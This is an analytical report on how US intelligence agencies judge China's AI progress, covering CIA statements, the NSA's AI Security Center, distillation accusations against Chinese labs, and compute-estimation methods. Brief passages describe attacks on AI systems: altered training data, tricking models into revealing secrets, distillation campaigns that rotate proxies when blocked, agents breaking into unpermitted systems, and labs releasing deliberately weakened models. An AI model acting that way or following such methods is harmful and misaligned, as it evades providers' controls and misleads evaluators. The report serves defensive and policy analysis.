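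The comparison with nuclear weapons could mislead anyone judging a rival's progress. A country that wants a bomb has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting its first weapon is a fairly clear event. AI capability comes in degrees, and people can copy it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire called "likely the most capable Chinese model" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot soon posted the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

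In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and notes that analysts have also likened AI to electricity. The analogy affects what an intelligence agency looks for, since the main task is to find out whether a rival is about to get AI if it is like a bomb, but analysts should pay more attention to how widely the rival uses it if it is like electricity. The 2026 threat assessment credits China with success in using AI widely.

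Ratcliffe's most concrete evidence that technology is changing war was about drones. He cited an estimate from open sources that a Russian recruit who reaches the battlefield in Ukraine survives only 20 to 35 minutes, largely because of drones. But cheap drones don't need frontier AI, so the estimate doesn't support the nuclear comparison.

The audience may also have led Ratcliffe to stress how much technology matters. Many of the people in the room worked for companies that sell technology to the government, and he wanted their help. He more or less apologized for how hard the CIA had been to work with. Buying a new technology and checking its security had often taken three years or more, and he was aiming for six months.

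### Who is ahead, according to Ratcliffe

Ratcliffe said more about China on December 5, 2026, when Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed him on stage at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The fullest account of his remarks on the AI race is Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek-language news report that draws partly on the Associated Press (AP). According to this report, Ratcliffe said that whoever wins today's technology race will lead the world tomorrow. He considered the United States ahead of China in developing the strongest models but acknowledged that China had narrowed the gap in some areas. He also said that humans should make the final decisions.

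It is risky to rely heavily on his exact wording because it comes from a translation, but the claim about the American lead has separate support. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026), also reported that he said the United States had a lead in the race for better AI models.

This goes further than the March 2026 threat assessment, which called China the most capable competitor without saying whether the gap was growing or shrinking. But Ratcliffe did not name the areas in which China had gained, or make clear whether he was comparing only released models or also those that companies had kept private. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the gap between released models will understate the real one.

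Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was more specific than Ratcliffe. He said in October 2026 that the United States had a lead of about six months at the frontier, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan had left office almost two years earlier, so the figure is unlikely to come from current intelligence.

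He was much more precise about other countries. In the same interview, he said Russia was unlikely to end its war in Ukraine that winter. He put Russian losses at 700,000 dead and 1.5 million wounded, according to BNS's *CŽA vadovas* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AP report. He also said American intelligence knew exactly what Iran was doing in its nuclear program. No published account reports him claiming similar knowledge of Chinese AI labs. He may have been protecting sources, or the CIA may know less about the labs.

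Ratcliffe's remarks on AI lack the probability, confidence level and any dissents that would normally accompany a formal judgment agreed among the agencies. They could still reflect a classified judgment, since a director who reads the agency's analysis every day is unlikely to contradict it casually in public. CIA analysts therefore probably agree with him that the United States leads in AI, especially as few outside experts dispute it. There is much less reason to think they share his view that the winner of the race will lead the world, because that view depends on a theory of how technology turns into power.

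Ratcliffe and Ellis have also described the race in different ways. In June, Ratcliffe said the future belonged to the nation that "best harnesses" technology. A country could do that with slightly inferior models if it used them widely and well. In December he spoke of winning a race, which suggests an end point. Ellis's description covered protecting and governing AI as well as building it. A country could be ahead by one of these standards and behind by another, so it isn't clear what the CIA's leaders would count as losing.

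### The CIA and the Nvidia affair

The December interview was newsworthy largely because of a scandal at Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a Chinese businesswoman named Alice Huang. According to the newspaper, she had communicated with China's main spy service and passed information to it. Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026) summarizes that report and a later Times report on a memo, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, about her contacts.

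Jensen Huang resigned in November and returned after Trump called for his reinstatement. Huang denies breaking export control laws, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026). He also disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

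Ratcliffe described the CIA's part in general terms, saying the agency "did exactly what you'd want" by identifying national security concerns and telling policymakers about them (AP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *CIA Chief*). He also said the CIA had been monitoring China's attempts to acquire advanced American chip technology, and he referred to work by several US agencies to track Alice Huang's contacts. He left questions about Jensen Huang's security clearance to other agencies because the CIA is not responsible for matters involving US nationals.

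Reporters disagreed about how much he had confirmed. The Times wrote that he had "broadly confirmed" the ties between Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence. The AP found him "notably reticent and vague" about the security risks of the relationship and about whether smugglers had taken advanced chips to China. He told Baier that he didn't want to give "a classified answer in an unclassified setting".

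The AP's description seems more accurate. When Baier asked directly about Alice Huang's alleged links with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, Ratcliffe replied that "any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law" and must share information with the intelligence services. He cited a law on "military civilian fusion", but that is a policy for sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. The law usually cited for a duty to help the intelligence services is a 2017 law on national intelligence. In either case, his argument applies to more than a billion people, so it is not evidence about Huang in particular. His reference to tracking her contacts is more informative because it shows that American agencies had taken an interest in her, but he did not say what they had found.

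Ratcliffe was glad to be having "this conversation now, as opposed to a year from now". He may have feared that the American lead would be smaller by then, or he may have meant only that another year of leaks would do more damage.

The chips are the most important part of the affair for judging China's progress in AI. Intelligence agencies have long recruited people who know about smuggling routes and followed suspected agents' contacts, but finding out how good a lab's unreleased model is may be much harder. The CIA could therefore know a fair amount about the hardware reaching Chinese labs but little about what the labs do with it. If smugglers have delivered large numbers of advanced chips, estimates of China's training compute that count only legal sales and domestic production are too low. Ratcliffe gave no figure that outsiders could use to correct them.

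## Does the NSA's AI Security Center assess foreign AI programs?

The NSA's AI Security Center (AISC) probably doesn't assess foreign AI programs beyond what it needs to know to protect American ones. Its publicly known tasks from presidents and Congress are to defend AI systems and to test how much they could help hackers, and its publications consist of security advice. In June 2026 President Trump told the Director of National Intelligence, not the center, to prioritize analyzing foreign AI. The rest of the NSA may well study foreign labs, since the agency intercepts foreign communications. In September 2026 the NSA also co-signed an unusually specific public accusation about how Chinese labs build their models.

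### A security office with access to intelligence

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center on September 28, 2023. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that the center would develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks to help the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors adopt AI securely. Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". For example, a model might learn the wrong thing from training data that an attacker has altered, or a user might trick it into revealing secrets.

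The center probably uses intelligence about foreign spies and hackers to give better security advice. In the announcement, Nakasone called it the NSA's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights", as quoted in MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. That phrase could also describe a team that studies foreign AI, but the same sentence goes on to guidelines and risk frameworks "for AI security", and Nakasone then promised to help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. The Associated Press headlined its report *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), but Nakasone's reported remarks are about rivals stealing American AI and corrupting its use. He did not talk about measuring what they could build themselves.

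The center's position inside the NSA supports this reading. The AI Security Center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, on the side of the agency that protects American systems, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The NSA's website still listed it there in October 2026. A report based on a Chinese lab's intercepted emails would normally start on the side that intercepts communications.

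In May 2025 the center published guidance on AI data security with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers three risks: bad data from outside suppliers, data that attackers have deliberately changed, and "data drift", when the inputs a system receives in use gradually stop resembling its training data. The remedies include encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from. The guidance is useful to organizations such as power companies, but it does not cover how capable Chinese AI is.

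In a newer publication from October 2026, the NSA (2026), CISA, the Commerce Department's AI testing body and others recommend ten practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into systems they had no permission to enter. By then the NSA was calling the center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a September executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the center has begun to study superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than people.

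### Orders from two presidents and Congress

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave the center 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would lead the unclassified testing. Biden also told the center and several other agencies to publish guidance on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. He assigned ODNI and White House staff to review whether the agencies were watching closely enough for foreign threats to American AI.

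Biden did not limit the classified tests to American models. The center could have downloaded a Chinese model and compared its hacking ability with that of an American one, which would have been a small net assessment. The NSA has not published any such comparison, and would have had good reason to keep one secret.

Congress put the center into law two months later. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* requires it to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning to manipulate it in order to undermine its security. The center must also promote secure adoption of AI and do anything else the NSA's director considers appropriate. That last clause would let the director assign it foreign assessments. The director can't close the center before December 2027, three years after the law took effect, and must explain the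 decision to the intelligence committees six months in advance.

A year later, Congress added guidance in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes this as a task for the center, though the law addresses the detailed instructions to the NSA's director. One instruction comes close to requiring an assessment of foreign programs. The director must identify which parts of the AI supply chain and development process would help adversaries make progress on advanced AI if they got access to them. This is hard to do well without knowing what the adversary lacks. For example, a lab with good researchers but too few chips would gain a great deal from a finished model, but one with plenty of chips might gain more from a description of how to train it.

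Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mentions the center once. The center is to work with other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". These partnerships may involve sharing intelligence about threats, practice attacks on AI systems and help with vetting staff. A separate paragraph requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips to models and their uses. The director must coordinate this with the other agencies, so the NSA will presumably contribute.

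Classified testing continues in another form under an executive order Trump signed three days before the memorandum. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order does not mention the center, which may or may not do this work.

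| Task | Origin | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance against manipulation of AI systems, and promotion of secure adoption | U.S. Congress, 2024 | still law |
| Guidance against theft by foreign states | U.S. Congress, 2025 | still law |
| Classified tests of models' hacking ability | Biden, 2024 | canceled; the NSA's director has a similar task under the June 2026 order |
| Unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities | Biden, 2024 | canceled, but overlaps with the duties in law |
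| Partnerships with AI companies against theft and distillation | White House, June 2026 | in force |

If enacted, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the AI Security Center run a three-year trial in which it shares intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. Only companies that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could join. The House committee approved its own bill in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

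### The NSA and the American labs

The NSA is now more involved with American AI companies than Nakasone's announcement suggested. In August 2026, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model.

Companies can't opt out of the NSA's classification of a model, even if they refuse to hand the model over early. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complaining that the decision rests on a benchmark developers can neither see nor contest. Keeping the benchmark secret does help with assessing foreign models, because a foreign lab can't train its model to do well on a test it has never seen.

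The White House has left open-weight models, which anyone can download, out of the voluntary testing program. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of their models this way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can still assess these models, since the program is for early access and the agency needs no permission to download a model after release. But by then attackers can get the model too, and the lab may have a better one it has not released.

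In December the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the companies to counter them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Two days earlier, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) had described a secret effort connected with AI's threat to encryption. The NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

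These contacts could also make the NSA better at judging foreign AI. A net assessment compares American and foreign capabilities, and the government usually doesn't know what American labs have built in private. The NSA has not said whether it passes what it learns from the labs to the analysts who study China.

### A warning about AI and cyberattacks

On June 22, 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of greatly speeding up cyber threats were months away. The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment contains no forecast of AI capabilities with a rough date.

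The forecast does not require much knowledge of any foreign program, however. Anthropic had already withheld the first version of its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. Anyone who knew about Mythos could predict that other developers would build something similar. It is harder to predict how soon a Chinese lab will do so, which depends partly on how much that lab can copy.

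### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original version, the weaker model, or "student", learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model, or "teacher", assigns to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 5 percent, the student learns both numbers, which contain more information than the right answer alone. Outsiders usually can't see all these probabilities, so they send the teacher many questions, save its written answers, and train the student to produce similar ones.

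The most valuable answers often include the teacher model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it generates before answering. A student model trained only on final answers has to learn the method without examples of it. Many companies hide or summarize their models' reasoning partly for this reason.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

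### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In their advisory of September 8, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say DeepSeek used the material to train its V3 and R1 models, and Alibaba used it to improve its Qwen models.

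They describe how the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity, and through a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around American companies' geographic restrictions. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched automatically to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to detect whether a provider was deliberately spoiling them.

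This is good evidence of organized copying, if the agencies have described it accurately. Much of the evidence probably came from American companies, whose records would show suspicious accounts and requests. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, which is a much weaker charge than saying it ordered the copying.

It is harder to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy and makes their development "significantly" faster and cheaper. The executive summary includes no estimate of how many months or dollars the companies saved. The volume of copied text doesn't settle the question either, because a small amount of good material can matter a lot late in training. Even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. But DeepSeek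 made several smaller models much better at mathematics with only about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems solved with R1's help.

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The agencies partly agree, calling it "legitimate and useful" in AI research. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though it can breach the terms of use customers accept. Reuters also cited an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

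The second view seems more plausible. DeepSeek published the method it used to teach R1 to reason, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and outside researchers soon got similar effects in small models. DeepSeek also denied in 2025 that R1 had learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It has an obvious interest in denying this, and US agencies may have evidence they can't publish. But even if DeepSeek did copy on a large scale, it could still have done good research.

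### What copying reveals about a rival's own ability

Analysts who want to know what a Chinese lab will build next have to separate what it can do by itself from what it has copied. Suppose, hypothetically, that its newest model matches the best American model of six months ago, and that the lab would have needed four more months without copying. Its product is six months behind, but its own research is about ten months behind. The six-month figure is more useful to an official worried about cyberattacks today, while the ten-month figure is a better guide to what would happen if American companies stopped the copying.

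The four-month estimate is the least certain part of this calculation, because nobody can rerun the lab's history without distillation. If the true figure is one month, the analyst has underestimated the lab by three months, and a president who cuts off its access will slow the lab less than expected.

Analysts can narrow the uncertainty by watching whether a lab slows down after American companies block its accounts, though a chip shortage could have the same effect. They can also test its models on unfamiliar problems. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters but gained little on tasks that the copied examples did not cover. Those models were small and early, and DeepSeek's later success with 800,000 examples suggests that copied reasoning carries over better than copied style.

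It also matters a great deal what the rival took.

| What the rival obtained | What it gains at once | What this suggests about its own ability |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | examples for training a similar model | its research may be weaker than its test scores, and it needs access to newer models to keep up |
| A model's weights | a working copy, without the cost of training | very little, since it has not shown that it can train such a model |
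| Training methods | a better way to train its own models | its ability has really improved, and will stay improved after the theft ends |

Analysts can make these corrections only for thefts they know about. The former officials who warned the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 about spying on American AI labs did not think US agencies were keeping up with it. If they are right, analysts may be crediting Chinese researchers with advances that came from American labs. The center's work on protecting companies could therefore improve estimates of China, if what it learns about thefts reaches the analysts who write those estimates.

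The dispute over distillation also affects estimates of how likely China is to reach AGI first. A lab can improve a copied model with its own research, but a lab that depends mainly on copying has to wait for someone else to build a stronger model. If the advisory is right that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy, they are more likely to reach AGI after an American lab than before it, though perhaps only a few months later. If distillation is one factor among several, there is less reason to assume that an American lab would be first.

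## What can an intelligence service observe of a foreign AI program?

An intelligence service can probably learn a lot about a rival's chips, buildings and released models, but much less about its training methods and unreleased models, which matter more for judging whether a lab is close to AGI. US agencies do not publish what they collect on Chinese labs. Outside researchers do some of the same work with commercial satellite images, company filings and downloaded models, and their results give a rough minimum for what the agencies can see.

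### Chips

An analyst who knows how many chips a lab has can estimate the most compute it could use for training. Legal purchases are fairly easy to follow, because sellers keep records and need American export licenses for the more advanced chips. Smuggling leaves weaker evidence, such as shipping documents, resellers' advertisements and occasional criminal cases. For chips made in China, an analyst has to estimate how many a factory produces and how many of those work. These chips are becoming more important. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released a large model compatible with Huawei's chips, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

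The number of chips a company has sets a ceiling on its training compute, but that ceiling can be far above what the company used to train a given model. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips of a weaker type that Nvidia made for China. Both statements could be true, since a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. But an analyst who assumed that all 50,000 had worked on V3 would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of at least 24.

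Analysts can also undercount the chips a Chinese lab uses. The lab can buy chips through shell companies, or it can rent computing power in a third country, in which case the chips never enter China.

### Data centers seen from above

A cluster of 50,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts if each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A purpose-built site of that size is hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds such sites through news reports and satellite images, adds any permits and company disclosures, and then estimates their power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is a particularly useful clue because it usually stands around the building or on the roof. The researchers count the cooling units, and sometimes the fans on each unit, to work out how much power a site uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers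 Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of a data center are running.

Power is only a rough guide to compute. If two sites use the same amount of power but one has chips that perform half as many operations per watt, it provides half the compute, yet the two may look identical in satellite images. Analysts also can't tell from heat whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Permit records that help researchers in the United States may be much harder to obtain in China.

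A rival could hide a cluster inside a commercial cloud data center, or next to a factory whose heat and power use would mask it. It could also divide the work among several sites, with some loss of efficiency. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, no comprehensive public database of data centers exists, so analysts can't find a secret site just by looking for buildings missing from a register.

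Inspectors would probably need the owner's cooperation to verify what happens inside a data center. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would require governments to install special-purpose hardware in data centers. A rival might accept such hardware as part of a treaty, but not simply to help US intelligence agencies.

### From chips to capability

Suppose the agencies know exactly what hardware a foreign lab has and how it uses it. The lab runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

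50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

To judge what that compute can produce, the analyst also needs to know how good the lab's methods are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. It uses families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

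If the rival's methods are a year behind what the analyst assumes, the cluster is equivalent to only about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the assumed level of efficiency. If they are a year ahead, it is equivalent to about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The higher figure is 36 times the lower one, even though the analyst is right about the hardware. Miscounting the chips by a factor of two either way would give a range of only about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Intelligence agencies are good at tasks like counting chips, but counting them better would reduce only the smaller of these two errors.

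The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues found anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement per year. Being wrong by a year in either direction would make no difference at the bottom of that range, but would spread the estimate over a factor of 2,500 at the top.

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 make compute look like an even weaker indicator. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had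 generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

One of those outsiders, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Nesov halved the hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov also reconsidered the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the total for the same chips over the same 90 days depends heavily on which precision was used. If a careful outsider can be this wrong about an American company with products on sale, the agencies could easily make similar mistakes about a secretive lab in China.

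Training runs that use fewer chips are easier to hide. A lab with chips like those in the example could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days with about 32,000 of them. Over a full year it would need only about 8,000, which would draw roughly 11 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial data center. A government that couldn't find such a cluster couldn't credibly threaten to attack it. But by the time the slower lab finished, its competitors would have another year's worth of better methods.

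A rival lab may need more compute than this suggests. A figure for one model leaves out the compute a lab needs for experiments. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese lab might need more for the same result. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" of its models, and Nesov points out that its strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, a rival with those methods would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it.

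Compute is still useful for ruling labs out, since one with a hundred chips is very unlikely to be training a frontier model, however good its researchers are. But compute is a poor way to rank labs that all have thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and DeepSeek's R1 about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly 90 times fewer. Yet Grok 3 scores 138.7 on Epoch's index of capabilities and R1 scores 139.3. Two things that an analyst looking only at the hardware would miss may help explain the similar scores: R1 reasons at length before answering, and US agencies say that DeepSeek also used outputs copied from American models to train it.

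### Hiring and published research

Hiring can show what a lab is trying to do. If it suddenly recruits engineers who adapt software to Huawei's chips, it probably expects to have fewer Nvidia chips. If several people leave an American lab's reinforcement learning team for the same Chinese company, they may take valuable methods with them. But a company can post job advertisements to impress investors. The number of researchers is also a weak measure of a lab's quality, because small teams have produced major advances in AI. A lab that wanted to hide its plans could recruit through personal contacts and tell new staff to keep their employer off their public profiles.

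Published papers are better evidence about methods, and some Chinese labs publish a lot. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Epoch estimates 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V3, which it labels "Confident". It labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 "Speculative" and gives no estimate for most Claude models. Outsiders have therefore often known more about the compute behind Chinese models than behind American ones.

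Counting papers is much less informative than reading them. China accounts for 41 percent of top AI papers, but the United States produced more leading models, 50 to China's 30, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as summarized in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Labs also rarely publish the methods that failed or the ones they most want to keep from competitors.

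A rival can hide its research by not publishing it, though stopping suddenly may attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. The same inference is riskier for AI because companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons, as most American frontier labs did years ago.

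### Intercepted messages and human sources

Intercepted communications could reveal things that satellite images and published papers can't, such as the results of a training run, the date of the next one, or a complaint that a run failed. But people exaggerate to their bosses and joke with their colleagues, so a message that a new model "beats Fable" might refer to only one test out of thirty. A lab can also limit what outsiders learn by encrypting its messages, keeping its research network off the internet, and discussing the most important results in person.

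Even a genuine internal figure can mislead analysts. A lab's pretraining loss might be one of the most valuable things to steal. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. However, Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Companies also calculate loss on different collections of text, so an analyst could not safely compare a stolen Chinese figure with an American one.

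A human source inside a lab could explain the figure and say what the lab's leaders intend, which is very hard to infer from hardware. But someone with the right access is difficult to find. An employee who manages the data center may know the number of chips but not the test results, and a government official may know only what the lab told the ministry when it asked for money. A lab can make the search harder by dividing information among teams, and a security service can send people who pretend to volunteer as sources. Recruiting a source may take years, and a description of the best model can be out of date in months.

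China has also been a particularly dangerous place to spy. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the Chinese government had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether they have recruited anyone in a Chinese AI lab.

Analysts would normally look for agreement between different kinds of evidence, but the reports need to be independent. If a founder exaggerates a result at a staff meeting, the claim may reach Washington through an intercepted message, an official's report and a recruited employee, but together these are not much better evidence than one report because all three repeat what the founder said.

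### Testing the models that Chinese labs release

A released model is the best evidence of capability because an analyst can test it rather than infer its abilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It first checks its setup by reproducing the developer's scores on a public test. The developer can still mislead CAISI. Questions from public tests may be in the training data, and a lab that wanted to look harmless could release a version that is worse at hacking than the one it kept.

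Several groups use such tests to estimate how far behind China is. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Arena ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two answers. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much less favorable result for the model.

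| Source | Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | models from 2023 to late 2025 | best Chinese and best US models, many tests | China 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | scores of top US and Chinese models | US ahead by 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | about 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek, in CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 months behind |
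| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models | open-weight 4 months behind on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Arena, in Axios | July 2026 | Kimi K3, by users' votes | ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber only | "significantly below" the best US models |

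The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 percent right and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 92 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and Opus 60. A test can no longer distinguish strong models when nearly all of them score above 90 percent, so a developer that picks such tests will appear to have caught up. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to look strong. It has published its scores and most of its method, so outsiders can check much of the work.

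CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and estimates both by finding the values that best fit the test results. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 7 percent of the time. CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag by finding the American model it matched, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

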